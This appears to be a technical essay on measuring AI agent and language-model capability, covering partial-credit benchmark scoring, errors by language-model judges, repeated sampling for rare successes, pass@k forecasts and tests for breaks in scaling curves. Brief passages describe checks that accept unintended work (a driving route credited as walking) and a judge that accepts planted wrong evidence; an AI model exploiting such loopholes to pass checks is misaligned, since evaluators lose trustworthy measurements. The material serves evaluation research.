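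AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved one of these ranges in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On an all-or-nothing plot, this is about as sharp a rise as possible. The completion counts don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped one step short or near the beginning, which would greatly affect whether the rise was predictable.

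### Full completion and average scores in 2026

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks of ordinary computer work, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, a bank website and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and the evaluator checks the computer's final state against all of them, regardless of the order in which the agent worked. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full with an average score of 54.8%.

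These two figures rule out a simple picture in which every checkpoint is equally hard and independent of the rest. If the agent passed each one 54.8% of the time, it would pass all 27 about once in ten million attempts. To complete 20.6% of tasks it would have to pass each checkpoint 94% of the time. The results must therefore be uneven, with some tasks almost entirely right and others mostly wrong, so nobody should multiply the average score to estimate full success. It is more informative to remove the completed tasks and see how well the agent did on the rest:

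| Benchmark | Best agent | Fully completed | Average score | Average score where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 30% | 69% | 55% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 55% | 43% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Grok 4.5 | 20% | 51% | 39% |
| PPT-Eval | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 57% | 22% |
| Bank-World, single instruction | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 64% | 20% |
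| Bank-World, longer exchanges | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 54% | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The rows show how much each average depends on credit for unfinished tasks. They don't show which benchmark is harder, because they cover different tasks and models. On PPT-Eval and Bank-World, most of the average comes from tasks that the agent completed, so the average score would move much like the full-success rate. On the other three, an agent could raise its average a great deal without completing any more tasks.

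Models with similar average scores can also differ in how often they complete a task. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had average scores of 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. The difference is about six tasks out of 108, and some of it could be luck. The gap between average score and completion rate grows with task length. Both models fully completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes, even though their average scores remained high on the longest tasks. A plot of full completion alone would make it look as if the models could make no progress on those tasks.

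Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows how much information an all-or-nothing score can discard when most runs fail. Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task, for 782 runs. Only 50 runs scored at least 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. Ten of the models never earned a perfect score, so a strict evaluation would rank them equal, but their average scores differ. For example, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 never reached 0.95 on any task, but averaged 0.25 and 0.10.

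The paper's main result counts a run as a success if it scores at least 0.95, which turns partial credit back into pass or fail. Raising the cutoff from 0.95 to 1.0 reduces the number of tasks Grok 4.5 passes from 13 to 9 of 46 and halves the average pass rate across models, from 6.4% to 3.2%.

Near misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, outnumbered passes by 90 to 50. Li and colleagues expect near misses to reveal progress before the completion rate does. This is plausible, but confirming it would take more than one round of testing, to see whether later models complete the tasks that earlier ones nearly completed. A run that scores 0.94 may have failed on a small formatting error, which the next model will probably avoid, or on the one hard part of the task.

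On Bank-World, four models made 1,600 attempts, and only 130 of them received a score between 0 and 1. Nearly all the other attempts that fell short scored 0 because they failed a critical item. Rupawalla's scores could therefore rise almost as abruptly as the rate of full success, even though the benchmark awards partial credit. On the tasks with a single instruction, agents reached the right main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of those they failed to carry out the actions it required. Separate results like these are more informative, because an evaluator could track deciding and acting separately from one model to the next.

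Scoring a failed task as zero may be more honest for someone who needs the finished product. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on researching a topic and turning the results into documents, spreadsheets or slides. The best agent completed fewer than 3% of the 110 tasks, but its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%, depending on the measure. Many of its documents were unusable because it failed at visual steps such as putting the right image in the right place.

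Partial credit is most useful when no model completes the task. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. No agent finished a challenge in preliminary tests, but checkpoint scores, averaged over three attempts at each challenge, ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They tested only fairly cheap models, and AISI's results show that the leading systems of 2026 can do far more, so the scores mainly serve as an example of the method.

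Each of these challenges has one solution path, with its checkpoints in order, so the fraction passed is close to the furthest step reached. An agent can therefore score 35% while passing most of the steps it attempts. On a chain of ten equally hard steps, that score would correspond to a step success rate of about 80% and a complete solution in about one run out of ten. The preliminary tests produced no complete solutions, which suggests that the later steps were harder. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also saw agents make most of their progress in the first 20 actions of a run and then get lost.

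### Other routes, weights and easy steps

Checkpoints have to give credit for progress by any valid route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took theirs from solutions that people had published online, and note that a published solution may skip steps or describe only one of several routes. They recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route. This would be difficult for Zero Energy, because AISI did not build any particular route into it.

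XLANG Lab avoids the problem by looking only at the final state, so an agent can fill in a form before or after it collects the receipts and still get full credit. However, an agent that finds the right figure and later overwrites it with a wrong one scores the same as an agent that never found it. An evaluator plotting a capability curve may want to know that the first agent could find the figure, and would have to read the record of the run to learn this.

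The choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose one model always passes the six easy steps of a task and passes each of the four hard ones half of the time, while another passes each step 75% of the time. With equal weights, the first model leads 80% to 75%. If the hard steps count double, it trails 71% to 75%. Neither set of weights is wrong, so an evaluator should choose the weights before the test and check whether the conclusions hold under different ones.

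Splitting a step also changes its weight. An evaluator who writes three checkpoints for one action gives it three times the weight of an action with one checkpoint, even if every checkpoint counts the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from The Last Ones, whose 32 steps form 9 milestones. A run that completes half of the steps may have passed more or less than half of the milestones, depending on how many steps each one contains, so counting steps and counting milestones can give the same run different partial scores.

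Easy checkpoints raise the scores of weak agents. If three of ten checkpoints only require opening the right files, even a very weak agent scores 30%, and all meaningful progress happens in the remaining 70 points. Li and colleagues counter this by giving little weight to the checks that agents can see, which mostly cover file formats and simple examples, and most of the credit to hidden tests with harder inputs. An evaluator can also run an agent that does nothing useful and see what it scores. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) did this with four idle runs in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, and all four scored zero.

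A checkpoint may also give credit for work that its designer didn't mean to accept. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the places along the way, a driving route also earns the credit. XLANG Lab looked for such loopholes by hand, in the records of agents' runs, and with tests that coding agents wrote. It also looked for correct work that the checks rejected, for example because of harmless formatting differences.

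### Errors by the grader

Most of the checks in *OSWORLD 2.0* are programs that inspect files and settings. XLANG Lab uses a language model to judge requirements that need judgment, such as whether an email is polite enough. These requirements account for 11.5% of the total score. Other benchmarks rely much more on language models as judges, and the judges' mistakes affect each scoring rule differently.

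If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the steps that an agent completes correctly, the measured fraction of steps passed on the ten-step task with a 95% step success rate falls only from 95% to 93%. Measured full success falls further, from 60% to 49%, because a single wrong rejection makes the whole run count as a failure.

A grader that accepts failed steps can hide a threshold. Qin and colleagues used a language model to check the records of agents' runs against lists of requirements. To test this judge, they replaced the decisive evidence for 218 requirements it had marked as met with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to "no" in 73.5% of cases and declined to answer in another 4.6%, but still accepted the requirement in the remaining 22%. If a grader accepted failed steps at that rate in the bottleneck example, the older model would appear to complete the whole task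 about 15% of the time, although it never does. The newer model's success would then look like part of a gradual rise.

Their study also shows that a judge can miss failures if it sees only the record of a run. In one case, the record supported all nine requirements on the list, but the file the agent saved failed the benchmark's own tests. People found this hard too. Annotators who rated progress from the records alone gave an average of 8.9 out of 10 to runs that passed the official tests and 7.9 to runs that failed them. Qin and colleagues let the judge abstain on items when the record doesn't contain enough evidence, and they calculate the score from the rest. This avoids counting missing evidence as failure, but it can leave few items to compare. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42% of items, and both runs received the same score in 58 of 74 pairs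 of one successful and one failed run.

A checklist still seems better than asking the judge for one overall mark. Qin and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. The figure was 69% for the checklist and 62% for an overall mark by the same judge, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The checklist also agreed with people's choice of the better of two runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the overall mark.

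Automatic graders also vary widely in quality. In the capture-the-flag study, a pair of people graded each of 60 runs and agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had one language model summarise each run and another grade the summary. Agreement with the human graders ranged from −0.33 to 0.72 across twelve combinations of models. It was below zero for all four combinations in which Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, presumably because the summaries left out or distorted the evidence.

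Even an evaluator that usually agrees with an expert will make many errors over a long list of checks. The evaluators that Gill and colleagues built agreed with an expert on 82% of 100 steps (kappa 0.64). If mistakes were independent, such an evaluator would grade all ten steps of a task correctly only 14% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues instead tested whole scores, using attempts that people had deliberately left at various stages of completion. The rank correlation between the rubric's scores and the intended stages was 0.77.

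A judge model's scores can be consistent across repeated runs and still differ from another model's. When Qin and colleagues used their judge to score the same 116 runs three times, agreement was 0.905 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they replaced it with a model from a different company, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.615.

The judges agreed much more closely on Bank-World, but changing the judge still changed the ranking. Rupawalla had both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same saved attempts. On the tasks with longer exchanges, they agreed on 96.4% of the requirements that needed judgment. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, at 0.538, and Gemini 4 Argon had 0.510. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, Gemini led Opus 5.5 by 0.571 to 0.566. The two models' 95% intervals overlapped widely even before the change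 of judge, so neither lead was secure.

Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of full success under both judges, and the judges agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an attempt fully succeeded. They agreed on this more often than on single requirements because an attempt that clearly fails one requirement fails overall, however they grade the others. Full success can therefore be the more stable measure when most attempts have an obvious fault, but it becomes fragile once agents get nearly everything right.

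Changing the judge raised Gemini's average by 0.061 and Opus 5.5's by 0.028, even though the agents' work was the same. A new judge introduced between two generations of models could produce a step of that size on a capability curve. Evaluators can prevent this by saving the records of old runs and regrading them whenever they change the judge.

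## Measuring very low success rates by repeated sampling

Partial credit can distinguish between models that never finish a task, but it measures something easier than finishing. Evaluators can instead keep the all-or-nothing score and have the model try the task repeatedly, thousands of times if necessary, until rare successes appear.

A model that scores zero on 100 questions may still have some ability. If its chance of success is 1% per question, it scores zero 37% of the time. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.003% after 100,000. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific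 underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that such a trial doesn't prove the drug never causes them.

The usual error bar, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable at very low success rates because it is calculated from the measured p. A score of zero gets an error bar of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations instead. For 0 correct out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

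### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a method called PassUntil for measuring rates far below 1%. They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest difference in success probability that it can detect. A test with 100 questions and one attempt at each moves in steps of one percentage point. With PassUntil, the evaluator samples answers to the same question repeatedly, grades each one immediately, and stops after r correct answers. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is

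PU = r/K

Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2. They capped K at 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for their other tests, so that sampling would stop even if the model never solved a question.

PassUntil leaves the target metric unchanged, so a program still has to pass all its unit tests and an answer still has to match exactly. Hu and colleagues, like Wei, care about the exact-match score itself and not a smoother substitute. They also note that a model's token probabilities can't replace sampling, even when a problem has only one correct answer, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. With GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, "123" can be written as one, two or three tokens.

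The ratio r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate, but for small r it is too high on average, because an early success raises it more than a late one lowers it. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is 0.69% with r = 1 and 0.2% with r = 2. With r = 1, the exaggeration grows as successes get rarer, which makes small models look better than they are and flattens the capability curve. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased when r is at least 2.

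The method needs r/p attempts on average to reach r successes at a success rate of p. Two successes at a rate of 1 in 100,000 take about 200,000 attempts, which is practical when a small model writes a short answer. An agent that works for eight hours per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand would need 2,000 attempts for two successes, or 16,000 hours of running time. Evaluators usually stop far sooner, as AISI did after ten runs per model on its simulated network attack. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems that gives every system a fixed budget, which determines how rare a success the test can detect.

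### Why the transformed success rate is a straight line

Under the product formula, the transformed success rate F falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count N. Hu and colleagues derive this from a more general version, in which each token i of the correct answer has its own loss, c_i N^(−α_i) + L_i, where L_i is that token's floor:

P = Π_i exp(−c_i N^(−α_i) − L_i)

They then make three simplifying assumptions. One way of writing the answer accounts for nearly all successes. The floors are zero, because a good enough model would always get the answer right. And every token improves at the same speed, so all the exponents equal α. Writing c for the sum of the c_i gives

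P = exp(−cN^(−α))

F = log(−log P) = log c − α log N

F falls as the success rate rises, from 2.4 at 0.001% to 1.5 at 1%, 0 at 37% and −2.3 at 90%. If the floors are not zero, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, −log P levels off at the sum of the floors and F flattens.

The same formula shows how much an evaluator gains from extra sampling. Going from a success rate of 0.001% to 1% divides −log P by 2.5, which takes a model about six times as large if α = 0.5, or fifteen times as large with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. So with a thousand times as many attempts, an evaluator can measure success rates in models six to fifteen times smaller. That is often enough to show whether performance improved gradually before a jump, but reaching even smaller models takes many more attempts.

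### Predicted and actual scores

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. They used only code for the first series and a mix of code and general text for the second. They fitted F to the six smaller models and predicted the score of the largest. Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-Bench tasks. Date Understanding requires reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie requires naming a film from a row of emojis.

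| Test and series | Actual score | Predicted, one curve for the test | Predicted, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

With one attempt at each of the 41 Emoji Movie questions, even the largest model would have scored zero about 90% of the time. But the success rates measured with PassUntil lay close to a straight line in F across the series. This is direct evidence that a flat stretch of scores can hide steady progress on the target metric itself.

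Most of the forecasts were much less accurate than the best one. With one curve per question, the prediction for HumanEval in the code series was off by 0.05% of the actual value, while the others were off by 3%, 2% and 19%. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Questions that the small models almost never passed had too few successes to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship they had found on easier questions. The per-question forecasts therefore relied partly on a continuous metric.

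In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested the same formula with training compute in place of N. They used twelve benchmarks and models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6·10^21 FLOPs, and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. This supports the straight line for larger models and a longer extrapolation. However, they fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so their fits leave out the range of rare successes where hidden progress would occur.

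### Three kinds of curvature

Since a power law in the loss makes F straight, Hu and colleagues use departures from a straight line to classify tasks:

- If F is straight, the task shows "scaling law growth".
- If F is convex, so that its fall slows down as models grow, the task shows "sub-scaling law growth".
- If F is concave, so that its fall speeds up, the task shows "super-scaling law growth", or "accelerated emergence".

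On an ordinary plot of success against scale, all three can look like a sudden rise from zero. The definition assumes a continuous curve, so a concave F doesn't imply a threshold, but forecasts from small models will be too low.

One common explanation for sudden gains is that a task has many steps and all of them have to succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't make F steepen if every step follows its own power law. Let k_i = c_i N^(−α_i) be the loss on step i. The success rates multiply, so the losses add up, and F = log(Σk_i). Write w_i for step i's share of the total loss. Differentiating with respect to log N gives

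slope of F = −Σ w_i α_i

rate of change of the slope = Σ w_i α_i² − (Σ w_i α_i)²

The second expression is the variance of the exponents, weighted by each step's share of the loss. A variance is never negative, so F is convex, and it is straight only if all the exponents are equal. Steps that improve quickly soon contribute almost nothing to the total loss, and the slowest step sets the pace. Here is a hypothetical task with a fast step (α = 1) and a slow one (α = 0.25), which both have a loss of 5 in the smallest model:

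| Relative model size | Loss on fast step | Loss on slow step | Success on both | Slope of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.005% | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.6% | −0.36 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 20% | −0.27 |

Success rises from almost zero to 20%, which would look like emergence on a coarse test, yet F flattens throughout. If the measured F steepens, multiplying smoothly improving steps is not the cause. One of the steps may itself steepen, the training data may have changed between models, or the test may mix easy and hard questions, which can also bend F.

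Hu and colleagues propose a different cause. A network may contain several circuits, groups of components that each carry out some computation, and any of them might solve the task. One could rely on memorised patterns and another on a general rule. If the model succeeds as often as its best circuit does, then

F = min_i (log c_i − α_i log N)

Each circuit gives a straight line, and the lowest of several straight lines is always concave. (Hu and colleagues call this majority voting, but their formula takes the best circuit.) Suppose one circuit has a loss of 5N^(−0.25) and another 50N^(−1), with N again relative to the smallest model. The first succeeds 0.7% of the time at the smallest size, 6% at ten times that size and 21% at a hundred times. At the same three sizes, the second succeeds practically 0%, 0.7% and 61% of the time. Their lines cross at about 22 times the smallest size. Fitting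 F to the first two sizes would therefore give a prediction of 21% for the third model, which would actually score 61%.

### The unnatural in-context learning tasks

Hu and colleagues looked for steepening on eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can learn an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. One task requires rewriting the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another uses the minus sign to mean addition. F was concave on five tasks. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models had no success in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge the shape.

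This is the best evidence from PassUntil that some abilities grow faster than the smooth power-law account allows, but it's thin because each task had only 20 questions and the largest model had only 2.4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means randomly redrawing the 20 questions many times and measuring how much the score varies. Bootstrap intervals can be far too narrow on small tests. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 questions and 80% with 30, while Wilson intervals did so about 96% of the time. PassUntil scores are rates instead of single passes and failures, so these exact figures don't apply to them. Judging whether the curvature is larger than the noise requires the standard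 errors of F and formal tests.

A curve that assumes two circuits fitted the five tasks better than a straight line did. But it has four adjustable constants instead of two, for at most seven models, so it should fit better. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits inside the networks, and they call their check of the hypothesis superficial. They fitted these curves to existing results and didn't use them to forecast a larger model's performance.

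### Forecasting success over many attempts

A low success rate can matter in practice because people can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single problem, so a rate of 0.1% becomes 63% over 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who has made n attempts at a problem, c of them successful, can estimate pass@k without bias for any k up to n:

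pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k above n, the evaluator has to extrapolate.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why very low success rates are hard to measure by repeated sampling. On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over a benchmark, it often shrinks only as a power of k, because a small share of very hard problems remains unsolved after many attempts. These problems have success rates below 1/n, which are too low to measure with n attempts per problem. The evaluator still knows how many problems had no success, and Schaeffer and colleagues use that number when they fit a distribution of problem difficulty.

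Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improved the fit by modelling the success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and by making more of the attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The researchers assume every attempt starts from scratch, so their forecasts don't cover an agent that reads its error messages and tries again.

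Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the success counts from n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across problems. For k above n, pass@k also depends on higher powers, so two sets of problems can give identical counts but different values of pass@k. Adding more problems doesn't remove this ambiguity. Using published records of 10,000 attempts per problem, they calculated how precisely 16 attempts per problem could have predicted the results of 1,000. Depending on the model and benchmark, the share of problems still unsolved was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. Fitting a beta distribution gives a single estimate only by assuming how success rates are distributed, and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K it underestimated the share still unsolved by a factor of at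 least 85. Even 10,000 attempts left 87 of 140 programming-contest problems without a success, and for each of these the evaluator knows only that the success rate is probably below 0.03%.

Some forecasts of rare events have nevertheless worked over a moderate range. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a model in wide use would do something harmful that it never did in testing. They measured the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in a small test set, converted it to −log(−log p), which is −F, then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values and extended it. The horizontal axis here is the number of prompts, not model size. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse cases. Most of these tests used probabilities read directly from the model,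 because repeated sampling took much more computation.

Mathematics benchmarks offer some evidence on whether rare successes predict what the next model can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 hard problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in an average single run and 46% at least once. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50%. It then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All of them failed, which puts an upper limit of 3% on the success rate for each problem. Epoch AI notes that a problem with ten steps that each succeed half the time has a success rate of about 0.1%. If all ten problems were of this kind, there would have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

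Later models tended to solve the problems that earlier ones had solved occasionally. Of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, models before GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 13 at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 but only 4 of the other 35, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A single success by any earlier model was therefore a strong sign that a problem was close to being solvable, though the same pattern would appear without any hidden progress if those 13 problems were just easier. The ceiling estimated for GPT-5 did not limit later models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 50% of the 290 problems, based on the results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

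### Chance baselines and lucky answers

PassUntil works only where guessing almost never succeeds. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time and has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. If its true advantage over guessing is 0.1 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 750,000 answers for that advantage to equal two standard errors. Where guessing never works, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts.

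To fit F to multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the accuracy Q:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On a four-option test, correcting for guessing turns a score of 28% into 4%. Q_random is estimated from the average score of ten tiny models, so it may not be exactly one divided by the number of options. The correction moves the baseline to zero but doesn't remove the noise from guessing, and F is undefined for scores at or below the baseline.

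Another remedy is to require a model to answer the same question correctly several times. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) reports that random guessing among five options would produce ten correct answers out of ten only once in ten million tries. This requirement filters out lucky guesses, but also the weak, unreliable ability that repeated sampling is meant to find.

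Open-ended questions can be guessable too. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. FrontierMath avoids this by using answers that are mostly large integers or complicated expressions. Hu and colleagues removed nine of their 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it", that a model might produce by accident. Small and large models produced these titles at similar rates. They also removed three date questions whose answers appeared in the prompt. They chose which questions to remove by their content. If they had instead removed every question whose success rate failed to rise with model size, the selection itself would have made the remaining curve smooth.

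A model can also reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between about 2 and 32. An evaluator looking for a success rate of 1 in 100,000 needs many more samples than that, but can read the few answers that passed. In one case, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

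Grading errors set a similar floor. If the grader rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the measured success rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proposes a way to allocate a fixed sampling budget. Its results extend to imperfect graders as long as m + f is below 1, where m is the share of correct answers the grader rejects and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Under that condition, a model with a higher true success rate still gets a higher measured one. But if f is 0.1%, a model that never succeeds scores 0.1%, and for a model with a true rate of 0.001%, wrong answers marked correct far outnumber real successes.

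Such a floor can also create false steepening. Suppose three models, each larger than the last by the same factor, have true success rates of 0.001%, 0.1% and 1.6%. F falls by 0.51 from each model to the next, as the smooth power-law account predicts. If the grader wrongly accepts 0.1% of failures, the measured rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 1.7%, and F falls by 0.10 and then by 0.42. An evaluator would classify this as accelerated emergence. Lucky answers have the same effect if they occur equally often at every model size. One of the five tasks on which Hu and colleagues found steepening asks the model only to repeat a list from the prompt. A small model might sometimes do this because it generally tends to copy, without having worked out the rule.

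## Statistical tests for a break in the curve

Even if the smooth power-law account is right, measured values of the transformed success rate F will scatter around the straight line it predicts. An evaluator who sees a bend therefore has to check that it is larger than measurement error would produce and sharp enough to suggest a threshold. Showing that a bend is sharp takes far more data than showing that it exists.

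### Four rival curves

Write x for the natural logarithm of scale. The competing models are then:

- one power law: F = A − αx
- two slopes joined at a breakpoint ψ: F = A − αx − δ(x − ψ)₊
- a level jump at ψ: F = A − αx − J·1(x > ψ)
- a smoothly broken power law: F = A − αx − δf·log(1 + e^((x − ψ)/f))

The term (x − ψ)₊ is zero before the breakpoint and x − ψ after it, so the exponent changes from α to α + δ. The term 1(x > ψ) switches from 0 to 1 at the breakpoint, which shifts the line after it down by J. Only the model with this second term has a gap in the curve. In the smooth version, f sets how gradual the change of slope is. The change goes from 10% to 90% complete over an 80-fold range of scale when f = 1, and over a 1.5-fold range when f = 0.1. As f approaches zero, the smooth curve approaches the two-slope one.

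The smooth curve is a special case of a formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed from astrophysics:

y = a + bN^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (N/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is any performance measure, N is the scale variable and a is the floor. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its initial slope on logarithmic axes. The slope changes by cᵢ at break i, which is at scale dᵢ, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. With one break, no floor and y = −log p, taking the logarithm of the formula gives the fourth model above.

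With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to known points proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested how well it predicted held-out points at larger scales. On language tasks with training data size on the horizontal axis, it gave the best extrapolation on 75% of tasks, while the most successful of four simpler formulas did so on 10%. On image classification, the figures were 69% and 14%. But on one BIG-Bench task, converting units of measurement, its error was seven times that of the best simpler formula.

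They define "emergent" behaviour as any curve with at least one break. This definition is very broad because it includes gentle changes of slope, and whether a curve meets it depends on what y measures. Under the smooth power-law account, the error rate is 1 − exp(−cN^(−α)). This stays close to 1 for small models and later falls as a power of N, so on logarithmic axes it bends at a success rate of roughly 37%. A fit would find a break there in the error rate but none in F. Curves with a flat start are common, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), and a plain power law can't reproduce them because it has no inflection point. But an inflection point rules out only a plain power law in the error rate, not the smooth power-law account, whose error curve always has one.

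The sharpest break that Caballero and colleagues describe is in four-digit addition. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each training-set size, and the curve became much steeper at about 415 examples. Their formula fit the break well, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

### Searching for the breakpoint

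Segmented regression is the standard way to fit two slopes that meet at a breakpoint ψ. If the evaluator knows ψ in advance, they can add (x − ψ)₊, which is zero below ψ and x − ψ above it, as an explanatory variable. They can then use an ordinary F-test (unrelated to the transformed success rate) to compare the squared error with and without that variable. If ψ is unknown, the evaluator tries many values and keeps the one that fits best.

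Searching for the best-fitting break invalidates the F-test, because the best of many candidate breaks will fit better than a typical one even when the true curve is straight. With seven equally spaced models and known measurement errors, a test at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm between 10% and 15% of the time if it treated the best-fitting break as one the evaluator had chosen beforehand.

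Counting ψ as one more fitted constant isn't a reliable fix, because the theory behind the F-test requires the data to contain information about every constant. If δ is zero, changing ψ doesn't change the curve, so the data contain no information about ψ.

The Davies test, named after the statistician Robert Davies, puts an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the search. If errors are normal and known, and c is the critical value for the best-fitting break's z-score (its estimated slope change divided by its standard error), the limit is

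P(false alarm) ≤ 2Φ(−c) + (L/π)·e^(−c²/2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term is the ordinary false-alarm rate for one fixed break. The second is the price of searching, and L measures how much the z-score can vary as the candidate break moves along the axis. For seven equally spaced models L is 2.2, and the evaluator should require a z-score of 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96. With fifty points, the requirement rises to about 2.7.

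D'Angelo (2024), in *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies*, recommends a test that avoids the search, the pseudo-score test that Vito Muggeo proposed in 2016. The evaluator averages the break term over a grid of possible positions, which gives one fixed shape φ̄. The test then measures how well this shape explains what the straight line leaves over:

s = φ̄ᵀ(I − A)y / √[σ² φ̄ᵀ(I − A)φ̄]

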